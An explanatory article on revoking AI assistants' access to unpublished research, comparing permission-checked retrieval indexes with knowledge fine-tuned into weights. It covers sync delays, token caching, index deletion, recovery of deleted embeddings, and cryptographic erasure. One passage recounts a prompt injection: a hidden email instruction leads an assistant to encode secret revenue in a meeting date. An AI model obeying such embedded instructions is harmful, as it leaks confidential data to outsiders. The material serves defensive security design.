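# Withdrawing access to research secrets: retrieval from an index compared with knowledge trained into model weights

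## Need-to-know, and the two places an AI model's knowledge can be kept

AI companies hold much unpublished research and let their internal AI models work with it. A company can put the documents in a searchable store, from which software fetches passages for the model when someone asks a question, or it can train the model on the documents, so that their content becomes part of the model. As long as everyone who uses the model may see all the documents, the choice depends mostly on cost and quality. It becomes a security matter when someone's access has to end, or when an investigator asks months later who obtained a particular result.

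### What a lab keeps secret, and why its models get it

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, or a scaling law (a measured relation between a model's size, its data, the computing power used and the result). Others apply after the main training, such as methods for learning from people's ratings of a model's answers. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. The study excludes raw datasets and model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour.

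The know-how is valuable. According to the same study, about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

Failed experiments and unreleased results are secrets too. A competitor who has the record of a failed experiment can skip the same expensive run. Figures for the Chinese company DeepSeek give some idea of the costs. It reported computing costs of 5.6 million dollars for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that remove or change one component to measure its effect. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars. That hardware also did other work, so the two figures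 do not show how much DeepSeek spent searching for the recipe, but the final run was clearly the smaller part of the total cost.

These secrets are hard to keep in one place. The same training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. Insights range in length from a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code, and they stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years.

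Labs give this material to their models because a model cannot help much with research it has no access to. Without the record of past failures, a research assistant may well propose a run that has already failed. Companies outside AI research have similar motives. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, mentions documents that follow the company's own templates and code completion that draws on internal repositories. The models with the most use for research secrets may also stay inside the labs. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the participants' reasoning is easy to follow, since an internal model could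 speed up its owner's research without helping anyone else's.

### Need-to-know, revocation and the audit trail

Need-to-know is the rule that a person or system may see a secret only if their current work requires it. The term comes from government secrecy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *need-to-know*, defines it as a decision that a prospective recipient requires specific information to carry out official duties. Seniority and general trustworthiness are not enough. The online glossary CIPedia, in *Need To Know*, applies the rule to processes and systems as well as individuals, so its version covers an AI model.

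In ordinary file systems, administrators apply the need-to-know rule with an access control list (ACL), a list of the people, groups or systems that may read a document.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one team at a lab has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on another team and decides which training data to collect next, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. In a company without restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. Afterwards, nobody can determine how many copies exist. Under need-to-know, the head of the recipe team sends Chen only a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all Chen's work requires. At a stricter level of security, the summary goes through a channel that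 logs the transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because this is the first transfer between the two teams.

An AI assistant that serves both teams can undo this arrangement. The study warns that internal tools with broad access might show restricted information to unauthorised users, and reports that security practitioners at leading AI companies consider this a growing concern.

Revocation means withdrawing someone's access. It prevents only future access and cannot erase what a person remembers, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements to protect that knowledge. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that the RAND study uses as a reference, requires organisations to notify the managers of user accounts when a user leaves or transfers, or when someone's need-to-know changes. Each organisation sets its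 own deadline for this notification. The catalogue also notes that revocation may lag behind the decision. If an administrator removes a user from a group, the change may take effect only when that user next tries to open a file. The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke access and the actual end of access. The catalogue's access rules apply to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", so they cover an AI agent that works under an employee's account.

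An audit trail is a record that can be used later to establish who obtained what, and when. This definition is stricter than NIST's entry for *audit log*, which describes a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. A log may record that an employee used an assistant at 14:05 without recording which secrets the answer contained.

### Internal access at OpenAI

A Reuters report from November 2026, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), describes how far practice can depart from need-to-know. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could also see details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. This was because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". It had also previously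 kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on the messaging service Slack.

The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI has an internal AI tool that finds company documents for employees. The tool figures in the criminal case over a recording device in one of OpenAI's conference rooms.

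OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of the five sources likewise said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. This is compatible with the complaint, which concerns the many projects that remained in the common repository. An outsider cannot tell how much sensitive work is still there, because OpenAI said only "much of" and the sources are anonymous.

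Separate repositories are the natural remedy on GitHub. As Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, GitHub grants read access to whole repositories, so it can't restrict who reads individual directories. Review rules can restrict who changes the code, but not who reads it. Plumb also describes how researchers from the security company Hacktron got from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to the internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. They took over an employee's account that was connected to the repository through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed one harmless code change, and stopped without reading the source code. The episode shows no actual loss of secrets, but it does show that an intruder who takes over an employee's account can reach whatever that employee can.

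### How retrieval works

Retrieval is finding documents at the moment of a question and placing their text in the model's input. The usual technical name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It depends on an index, a searchable store that engineers build beforehand, and it typically goes like this:

1. Software cuts each document into pieces, often a few hundred words long.
2. A separate, smaller model turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Pieces on similar subjects receive similar lists.
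3. The index stores a record for each piece, with its text, its embedding and labels such as the name of the source document and its ACL.
4. When a question arrives, the same smaller model turns it into an embedding as well, and the search returns the pieces whose embeddings lie closest.
5. Software adds those pieces to the model's input, next to the question, and the model generates its answer from both.

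A common measure of closeness multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the question's embedding was (0.8, 0.6). A piece about learning rates at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A piece about a failed training run at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and one about office leases at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. A search for the two best matches returns the first two pieces. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and large indexes use shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with every record.

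Answering a question does not change the model's weights. If an administrator removes a record, later searches cannot return it, but the removal does not delete any derived copies made from earlier answers. A derived copy is a summary, note, cache entry or piece of code that carries a document's content outside the document.

### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents. The model predicts each next word (or fragment of text) in a passage, and the training software measures the error in its predictions. The software then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a small step that way. The new weight is *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error measure, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which *L* grows with the weight, and η is the step size. Each further passage changes the same weights again.

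A toy model shows what this does to the separate documents. It has two weights, both starting at 0.5, and it multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the results. If *L* is half the squared error, the rule adds step size × shortfall × input to each weight.

Suppose document A supplies the inputs 1 and 1 with the correct answer 2. The model outputs 1, which is 1 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 both weights rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Document B supplies the inputs 1 and 2 with the correct answer 0.8. The model now outputs 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, which is 1 too high, so the first weight falls by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. Training ends with the weights at 0.5 and 0.4.

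Suppose the lab now wants to remove document A. Subtracting A's original nudge from the final weights gives (0.4, 0.3), but training on B alone from the same start would have given (0.43, 0.36). The results differ because B's nudge depended on A. Without A, the model would have been only 0.7 too high when it reached B, so B's nudge would have been smaller. In a real model, this dependence occurs across billions of weights and a great many passages.

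Companies accept this because fine-tuning has advantages. Bhatt and colleagues hold that it embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval does, and that it lowers running costs because the model needs less text in its input. They see retrieval as a complement to fine-tuned models, not a replacement. Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product, which the paper describes. They also stress that a fine-tuned model can repeat its training documents to people who aren't allowed to read them. Instead of changing the whole model, some labs train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to a model or detach from it. However, the documents used to train an adapter mix inside it in the same way.

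An index has a separate record for each document, with a name and a list of permitted readers, whereas a model's weights have no such records, and no single weight belongs to one document.

Removal is described in different terms for an index and for weights. In an index, soft deletion marks a record as deleted but leaves its data on disk, while cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. For weights, the strict standard is exact removal, which means producing the model that would have resulted from training without the withdrawn documents. In the toy case, that model is (0.43, 0.36). Unlearning is a looser standard, in which engineers change the trained weights, without full retraining, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the documents. Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after a little further training. Data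 attribution means estimating which training documents influenced a given output.

### Three withdrawals and a grant

Access to research secrets can end in several ways, and they differ in who loses it:

- An employee leaves a project. The documents stay in use and the rest of the team keeps its access, but this one person's work no longer requires them.
- A project closes to most staff. The lab decides that the work has become too sensitive, and a small group keeps access while perhaps hundreds of people lose it on the same day.
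- A model loses its clearance. The lab may want to offer the model to customers, for example, or to use it on a project whose members may not see the material. The researchers keep their documents, and the model must stop drawing on them.

A fourth kind of change is granting access. It belongs with the withdrawals because an employee who leaves one project usually joins another, so one transfer requires both. With an index, the administrator adds a name to an ACL. With weights, the lab gives a person access to a model already trained on the documents, or, if the newcomer is itself a model, trains it on them. Grants also determine how much there is to withdraw later, and auditors cannot establish who could see what unless the audit trail includes them.

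## Checking permission at every lookup

An index stores an access control list with every record, so software can check at each lookup whether the person asking may read that record. An administrator can revoke access by editing the list, without changing the model. However, the software often checks a copy of the list that can be hours or days old.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant which learning-rate schedules have failed on large models. In Azure AI Search, a service on which companies build such assistants, the lookup runs as follows, according to the manual from Microsoft:

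1. The employee signs in, and the company's sign-in service issues an access token, a signed digital pass that identifies the employee.
2. The assistant sends the question to the index with two credentials. One shows that the assistant itself may search the index, and the other is the employee's token.
3. The search service finds out which groups the employee belongs to, and builds a filter from the employee's identifier and those groups.
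4. The service compares the filter with the ACL on each record. One match is enough, so an employee whose name is not on the list can still qualify through a group.
5. The service returns the closest matches among the records that pass, and the assistant places only their text in the model's input.

The permission check happens outside the model, so no question, however it is worded, can make the model reveal a document whose text it never received. Since the index stores documents in pieces, each piece needs its own copy of the document's access control list (ACL), and developers have to set up this copying themselves.

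The procedure depends on knowing who is asking. Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, a comparable product from Amazon's cloud division AWS, accepts whatever email address the application supplies. AWS warns in *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* that its filter is therefore "not a security boundary", and that the application must verify the person's identity first. If a departed employee's address later goes to a new hire, the filter can apply the old permissions to the new hire.

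### Filtering before and after the search

Pre-filtering limits the search to records the person may read. Post-filtering searches everything and then discards the forbidden hits. Both methods protect the documents, as long as post-filtering discards the forbidden hits before any of their text reaches the model.

Post-filtering can leave too few results. Suppose the assistant requests ten documents and the employee is allowed to read a fifth of the collection. If the permitted documents are spread evenly among the matches, only two of the ten remain on average. To return ten, the software would have to fetch about 50 and check them all. Pre-filtering avoids this shortage, but it can affect search quality in other ways and needs a copy of the permissions inside the index.

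AWS combines the two. Its software filters on the copied permissions, then checks with the original source, such as the document service SharePoint, whether the person may still read each remaining document. According to AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases*, the software doesn't replace documents that fail this check, so the model may receive fewer passages than the assistant requested.

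The combination speeds up revocation but not new grants. The live check runs only on documents that pass the outdated filter, so it can remove documents from the results but cannot restore ones the filter has excluded. A researcher who joins a project must therefore wait for the next synchronisation to gain access.

### Copied permissions and permissions at the source

A search product can also query documents directly at their source. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, part of the manual for its workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, contrasts this "federation" with copying documents into an index. Federation needs no second copy, but the search results may be worse because the assistant has no index of its own.

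Copied permissions can also be incomplete. Azure AI Search handles at most 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and at most 32 per file in one of Microsoft's storage services. It may not enforce entries beyond those limits. Microsoft's guide to indexing SharePoint recommends querying SharePoint directly if a company needs the full permission model.

Some products have moved towards querying the source directly. Microsoft (2026) released connectors for its assistant Copilot that fetch data in real time under the user's identity and store no index. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that administrator-managed synchronisation is no longer available, and that ChatGPT users can connect Google Drive for live access instead.

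Live checks also have a delay. On its security blog, AWS says a permission change takes effect immediately when an application checks with the source, but its manual page *Document-level access controls* allows about two minutes for a change in SharePoint to affect the results. AWS also caches some sign-in credentials for up to an hour, and access may continue until the cache refreshes.

### Where revocation is delayed

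Most products refresh their copies of permissions on a schedule. According to Microsoft's manual for Copilot connectors, which bring documents from other systems into Copilot's index, a permission change can take up to 24 hours to update and depends on a full crawl of the source. Microsoft (2025) has since added more frequent permission updates to its product roadmap and marked them as launched in October 2026, so the 24 hours may no longer apply to every connector. The document-management product Therefore has its own connector to Copilot, with a delay of three to six hours, according to its *Copilot Connector Permissions*. Delays also occur in the sign-in service itself, as Microsoft documents for Entra.

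| Product and change | Documented delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise: separately scheduled update of users and groups | 30 minutes to 7 days, as the administrator chooses | Google Cloud |
| Copilot connectors: changed ACL | Up to 24 hours, before the newer updates | Microsoft |
| Therefore's Copilot connector: changed permission | 3 to 6 hours | Therefore |
| Azure AI Search: ACL of a single SharePoint file with its own permissions | Next successful indexing run | Microsoft |
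| Azure AI Search: ACL of a SharePoint folder or site, inherited by its files | No automatic update | Microsoft |
| Bedrock knowledge base with a live SharePoint check | About 2 minutes | AWS |
| Entra: disabled account, in services that receive revocation notices | Up to 15 minutes | Microsoft |
| Entra: changed group membership | Up to one day | Microsoft |

Research labs often set permissions on a whole folder. If an administrator removes someone from the folder's list, the Azure index keeps using the old list until somebody requests a refresh. Removing the person from a group on the list works better, because Azure looks up group membership for each query. Amazon's product copies group memberships at each synchronisation and relies on the live check to catch later changes. That check isn't available for documents in S3, Amazon's own storage service, where customers supply the permissions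 in a file.

Checking permission takes more work when groups contain other groups. An employee might belong to an evaluation team that is itself part of a larger group of project readers. Deleting the employee's own name from the project's ACL would not remove their access, because they would still have it through the team. To avoid tracing nested groups at every lookup, some systems store a flattened list of each person's direct and indirect memberships, which they must recompute after each change. Google engineers found that a single change could lead to tens of thousands of updates in such a list.

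Cached credentials cause a further delay. An access token usually contains its own expiry time and permissions, and the server that receives it checks only these contents and the signature. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the server doesn't check with the sign-in service again, so a token can keep working after the user's access has been withdrawn. Entra's tokens last an hour by default. For some services, Microsoft has added notices that cancel a token early when an administrator disables an account or resets a password. Tokens covered by these notices can last up to 28 hours.

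A change of group does not trigger such a notice. An employee who leaves the company can therefore lose access within 15 minutes, while one who only leaves a project may keep it for a day. Administrators can shorten the delay by revoking the person's sessions by hand.

Long-running agents make these problems worse. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that the usual practice of "authenticate once, trust for the session" does not work for AI agents, because their behaviour and security context change rapidly. If software checks an employee's rights only when an agent starts a 20-hour task, the agent can keep using access the employee has lost for up to 20 hours. An agent may also run under its own identity, and disabling the employee's account does not by itself cancel that identity's tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky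 Service Principals* (2026) discusses near-immediate revocation for such application identities in Entra.

A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

lookups exposed = lookup rate × exposure window

An agent that makes 120 lookups an hour can make 2,880 in a 24-hour window, 30 in 15 minutes and 4 in two minutes. An employee who makes 5 an hour over an eight-hour working day makes 40 in the same 24-hour window. Delays add up when one system copies from another. If a group change takes up to a day to reach the document service, and the index copies permissions from there every three hours, the window can last 27 hours and the agent can make 3,240 lookups. These are upper limits, since many of the lookups will concern other subjects, but a single lookup may return several secret passages.

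### The "new enemy" problem

The order of events can matter as much as the length of the delay. *Zanzibar*, a 2019 paper from Google by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that stores and checks permissions for services such as Google Drive and YouTube. The system held more than two trillion permission entries, with copies in more than 30 places around the world. Because the copies lag slightly behind one another, a server can apply an old permission to new content, which the engineers call the "new enemy" problem.

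Suppose a researcher named Lena leaves a project, and the following happens within a few seconds:

- At 10:00:00, the project lead removes Lena from the ACL of the results document.
- At 10:00:04, a colleague adds a new result to the document.
- At 10:00:06, Lena's assistant requests the document from a distant data centre, whose copy of the permissions dates from 09:59:58.

Lena is still on the list in that copy, so a simple check would release the new result, which she never had a right to read. The project lead correctly waited for the removal before anyone filed the result, but the distant server had not received the change.

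Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token called a "zookie". When the colleague saves the new result, Zanzibar issues a token that encodes the time, here 10:00:04, and the document service stores it with the new version. When Lena's assistant asks for the document, the service sends the token along with the permission check. The server may then use only permission data from 10:00:04 or later, which must include the removal at 10:00:00, so it refuses the request.

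This works only if the timestamps respect cause and effect. Zanzibar stores its permissions in Spanner, a Google database that guarantees that the removal gets an earlier timestamp than an addition that followed from it, even if the two changes happened in different parts of the world. Zanzibar also evaluates each check using permissions from a single point in time. Otherwise, if someone removed Lena from a folder and a colleague then moved new documents into it, a server that had received the move but not the removal would let Lena inherit access to the new documents.

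The token limits how old the permission data may be, because fetching the very latest data for every check would require slow communication between continents. Most requests concern content that has not changed in the past ten seconds, and a nearby copy is usually recent enough for them. In the week that Pang and colleagues measured, such checks outnumbered those that needed fresher data by about a hundred to one, and the median response time peaked at roughly 3 milliseconds. Because the copy may be slightly out of date, Lena might still open an unchanged document for a short time after the removal; the token protects only what colleagues added later.

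The same fault can last for hours in enterprise search. By default, Gemini Enterprise adds new and changed documents every three hours, but these partial updates do not include users and groups. Suppose an administrator schedules the user and group update for midnight each day. Lena leaves the project's group at 10:00, a colleague files a new result at 10:05, and the noon update adds it to the index. If the search relies on the copied group list, Lena can find the result from noon until midnight. A lab could apply Zanzibar's principle by withholding any record newer than the latest copy of the permissions.

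### Searching with the user's rights

All these checks fail if the assistant searches under the wrong identity. A service account belongs to a piece of software, and companies often give it broad access because it has to serve everyone. If the assistant uses such an account for every search, the document service cannot distinguish Lena's question from the project lead's. Removing Lena from the ACL then has no effect on what the assistant retrieves.

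A thread on Google's forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, describes a test user who had no rights to a database table but could still see its data through Gemini Enterprise. According to a reply in the thread, the assistant read the table through its own service account, which had separate permissions from the user's. Early test versions of Azure AI Search had a similar weakness. Until November 2025, an application with a valid service key received all documents even without a user token. Microsoft then changed the default so that requests without a user token return only public documents.

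The usual remedy is delegated identity, in which the agent acts with the rights of the person who gave it the task. Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* describes how an access token can name both the person and the agent, and list which agents may act for that person. When one agent passes work to another, the token can record the whole chain. Under need-to-know, the agent should reach a document only if both the person and the agent may read it. An agent without clearance for a project then cannot gain access merely because a cleared researcher uses it.

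Some systems keep a service account but check the user's rights at each operation. Amazon's live check, for example, uses an application credential to check in SharePoint whether a particular person may read each document. Employees don't have to sign in separately, but the credential has extensive rights, so a thief who obtains it can bypass the check.

OpenAI has adopted the delegated approach for at least one internal tool. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) presents an agent built around the company's own data and permissions. Its access is "pass-through", according to The Agent Stack's *The Data Agent Stack*, so employees can query only the tables they could already query. For documents from Slack and similar services, ZenML's *Building an AI Data Agent for Enterprise-Scale Analytics* describes a store that keeps permissions next to the embeddings and checks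 them when a question arrives. Such an agent enforces only existing permissions, so it does not narrow access to a shared repository such as OpenAI's monorepo.

### When several people take part

Limiting a search to documents that one person may read is not enough to protect a secret if other people will see the answer. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an email assistant. Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to find Project X's revenue and propose a date that matches the number. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox with her rights, finds that the revenue is 7 million dollars, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice notices nothing odd and sends the draft, which reveals the figure to Bob even though the assistant searched only documents she was allowed to read.

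Filters that look for suspicious instructions or secret-looking output catch such attacks only some of the time. The paper therefore proposes a fixed rule that the software must confirm that every participant in the exchange may read any retrieved text before that text reaches the model. The participants in an email are the sender and all recipients, and those in a shared document include everyone with read access. If Bob may not read the revenue figure, the software must leave it out or, if Alice reviews the drafts, get her explicit consent first. Asking Alice about the source document is safer than relying on her to notice the figure in the finished draft, where it may look like an ordinary date.

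The rule makes the assistant less useful, especially when there are many participants. Suppose Alice can read 1,000 project documents, Bob can read 400, and 150 are open to both. The assistant can use only those 150 when it writes to Bob on Alice's behalf. If they copy in Charlie, who can read 20 of the 150, it can use only those 20. If a recipient is outside the company, it may be able to use almost no internal material. Frequent requests for consent would recover some of the material, but they interrupt the work, and people may start approving them without much thought. The same restriction applies to fine-tuned models, so if no such model is open to all participants, the assistant must use a general public one.

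The rule is harder to apply when permissions change. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing ACLs to future work, so their guarantee depends on the lists being current. The delays in the table above therefore apply to every participant, and one outdated entry can be enough to wrongly admit a document. A person who joins a shared document next week can also read what the assistant wrote in it this week, although no check at the time could have accounted for them.

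A permission check cannot take back text that the software has already delivered. If Lena's assistant retrieved a passage about a failed training run yesterday, that passage may still be in the conversation, and the assistant can use it to answer a follow-up question without a new lookup. Closing the conversation prevents this, but Lena's notes and the assistant's stored memories can still contain the result.

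## Deleting documents from a search index and finding the copies

When an employee leaves a project, editing the ACL is enough, because the rest of the team still uses the documents. But sometimes a lab has to delete documents from the index, for example because a model has lost its clearance or someone indexed a file by mistake. Deletion can also protect against people whom a permission check does not stop, such as an intruder who copies the database files.

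One document leaves data in several places:

- the source file, including earlier versions of it
- the pieces of text that the indexing software cut from it
- the embedding of each piece
- the entries for those embeddings in the search graph, a network of links that the software follows to find similar pieces
- backups of all of these
- caches, where software keeps recent search results or answers for reuse

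If an administrator misses a copy, the document can reappear. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's file search tool returned snippets from a file after it was deleted. The assistant may also have produced derived copies, which are harder to find because they have no fixed location.

### Why deleted entries stay in the index

Many large indexes use a search graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). Each embedding is a point with links to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one point, moves to the neighbour closest to the question, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current point. The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every point, and the upper layers allow long jumps because they contain few.

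Suppose four points form a chain, A–B–C–D, and a search for something near D starts at A. If the software erases B and its links, the search can no longer reach C or D, even though both are still in the index. Real graphs have many alternative routes, so a single removal rarely does this much damage, but *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) reports that some points become unreachable after a long series of deletions and insertions.

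Soft deletion leaves a point out of the search results but still lets searches pass through it, which preserves the routes that depend on it. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) explains that this never frees any memory and makes searches longer. The alternative is to remove the point and link all its neighbours to one another, which also preserves the routes but can add many links to the graph. Removing a point with 16 neighbours could require up to 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 new links.

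According to *Curator* (2024), an HNSW index can reuse a deleted point's slot for a new one, which overwrites the old embedding. How long this takes depends on how often people add documents, and it may never happen in a closed project's index.

Soft deletion works against people who use only the search function. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 trials on five database products, and no deleted record appeared among the first 40 results. They also argue that a deleted record leaves an imprint on later searches, because inserting it changed the links around it. Their evidence is that the average position of the five best results moved after a deletion, and moved more than when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. However, the deleted record had been the top result. Removing it brings a replacement into the top five, which shifts the average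 even in an index without an imprint, so this test does not establish that one exists.

### What an intruder can recover from the files

Someone who reads the database files directly can ignore the deletion marks. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this reveals by loading 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems and treating 500 of them as deleted.

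In ChromaDB, the search interface no longer returned the 500 deleted records, but the files stayed the same size, and the researchers extracted all 500 embeddings from the files, practically unchanged. The type of FAISS index they used has no deletion function, so every embedding remained. Weaviate's file format prevented extraction, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests but does not prove that the data was still there.

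The researchers then used Vec2Text to turn the embeddings back into text. This model guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess. They measured the results mainly with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, if the original is "the run failed after the learning rate doubled" and the reconstruction is "the run improved after the learning rate fell", six of the eight words match in order, so the score is 0.75 even though the reconstruction reverses the finding.

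| Deleted records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Not measured by category |
| 98 biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 artificial patient histories | 0.290 | Age and gender in all records |
| 1,000 artificial clinical records with abbreviations | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, no birth dates or record numbers |
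| 100 real intensive-care notes | About 0.005 | Almost nothing |

A score of 0.207 means roughly a fifth of the words matched in order. Some of those matches are due to chance, since Vec2Text still wrote fluent generic text that scored about 0.073 when the researchers added so much noise that the embeddings no longer resembled the originals. The recovered names are better evidence. The researchers checked that the people and places named in 50 deleted records appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and Vec2Text still recovered at least one of those names from nine of the records.

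The tool did poorly on intensive-care notes because it had been trained on ordinary prose; the embeddings themselves were intact. After the researchers trained it further on 43,324 pairs of medical texts and widened its search, the score rose to 0.232 on the notes they kept for that test. The embedding model also matters, as the same attack scored only 0.020 on embeddings from OpenAI.

Technical research notes probably resemble the intensive-care notes more than Wikipedia, because they contain shorthand, project names and exact settings. Vec2Text recovered no birth dates or record numbers from the artificial clinical records, which suggests it would also miss most learning rates and batch sizes. The Wikipedia texts were also no more than 512 characters each, and a longer text has to fit into the same number of values. An off-the-shelf attack would therefore be more likely to reveal the subject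 of a note than a working recipe. But the subject can itself be a secret if it reveals to a competitor which approach a lab has tried. An intruder can also keep the files and wait for better tools, or train one on similar technical writing. Chakraborttii and colleagues name embeddings of proprietary code as a further risk, but did not test any.

In many systems the original text survives too, so the intruder doesn't need to reconstruct it. SQLite, a small database that ChromaDB uses for its records, normally leaves the contents of deleted rows in unused parts of the file until new data overwrites them. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026) planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in the memory of an AI assistant that stored its text in SQLite. After an ordinary deletion, they found all 35 word for word in the raw files. For exact numbers, leftover text is a greater danger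 than leftover embeddings.

These attacks require access to raw storage. A database administrator might have it, as might a thief with a backup or an outsider who finds a badly configured cloud folder. An employee who can only query the assistant cannot carry out these attacks. Reading the files directly bypasses the search service, so it leaves no trace in the service's log.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

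With cryptographic erasure, the lab only has to destroy the key, rather than overwrite every trace on disk. Without the key, the encrypted embeddings look like random numbers, so better reconstruction tools would not help an intruder.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose epoch key rotation, in which each user has a series of keys. When a user requests deletion, the software encrypts the user's vectors with the current key, discards that key and creates a new one for later data. Deleting 500 embeddings this way took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index. The researchers recovered no personal details afterwards.

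The comparison is slightly unfair to rebuilding. The researchers count a rebuild as a failure because an intruder may have copied the files beforehand, but they acknowledge that an intruder who copied the files before the key rotation could also read them. Their procedure encrypts the embeddings at deletion, so older backups still contain readable embeddings. A lab can avoid this by encrypting everything from the start. Destroying the key then makes the backups unreadable too, as long as none of them contains the key. The search software still has to decrypt embeddings in memory while it runs.

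The method's main weakness is the key. If the software stores keys in SQLite and deletes them in the ordinary way, the keys, like the door codes, can survive in unused parts of the database file. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore recommend keeping keys in separate, specially protected hardware.

Each key rotation also produces a signed proof of deletion. The software combines the user's identifier, the identifiers of the old and new keys and the time into a short digital fingerprint, and signs it. An auditor can verify who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. The signature proves that the lab declared the key destroyed, but it doesn't prove that the data is gone, because a copy of the key could exist elsewhere.

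Encrypted entries also remain in the search graph as meaningless points. In the test, the share of correct results among the top ten fell from 100% to 90.4%. The researchers suggest repairing the links or removing such entries regularly.

A lab must also decide how much data each key covers. One key per project lets an administrator erase a whole project in one step. But to remove a single document, the software would first have to re-encrypt all the others under a new key.

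### Why a deleted fact can still be answered

A lab deletes records, but the secret it wants to protect is usually a fact that other documents may also state. The audit by Tavakoli and Sanderson measures the difference between deleting records and removing access to the fact. They built a small assistant from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public language model, and a keyword search over Wikipedia. They drew their test questions from FEVER, a collection of factual claims linked to Wikipedia pages. Of these questions, 1,000 concerned facts on the pages they planned to revoke, and 8,268 concerned permitted pages and tested for side effects.

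The assistant answered the same questions in three conditions. In the first, nothing had changed. In the second, the researchers had deleted the revoked pages and rebuilt the index. In the third, the pages stayed in the index, but a filter removed them from the search results.

| Measure | Before revocation | After deletion | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that disclosed the revoked fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
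| Refusals | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Non-refused answers that cited a source | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval quality on permitted questions | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

While it was allowed to give the fact, the assistant did so in only 170 answers, or 17%. Disclosures fell to five after deletion (about 3% of the initial rate) and to ten with filtering. The margins of error for deletion and filtering overlap, so the audit does not show that deletion prevents disclosure better.

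Refusals count as successes in the disclosure figures because a refusal is the right response to a question about a deleted fact. The number of refusals more than doubled. An assistant that refused every question would also disclose nothing, so an audit has to include permitted questions.

The retrieval score measures how high the correct page ranks. A question scores 1 if the page comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if it isn't among the first ten. The table gives the average multiplied by 100. Deletion barely changed it, while filtering lowered it by nearly 12 points. Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the drop to weaker pages moving up to replace the revoked ones, but this can't fully explain it, because removing pages from a ranking never moves a permitted page down. The drop may come from the way this filter worked, so it is weak evidence against filtering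 in general.

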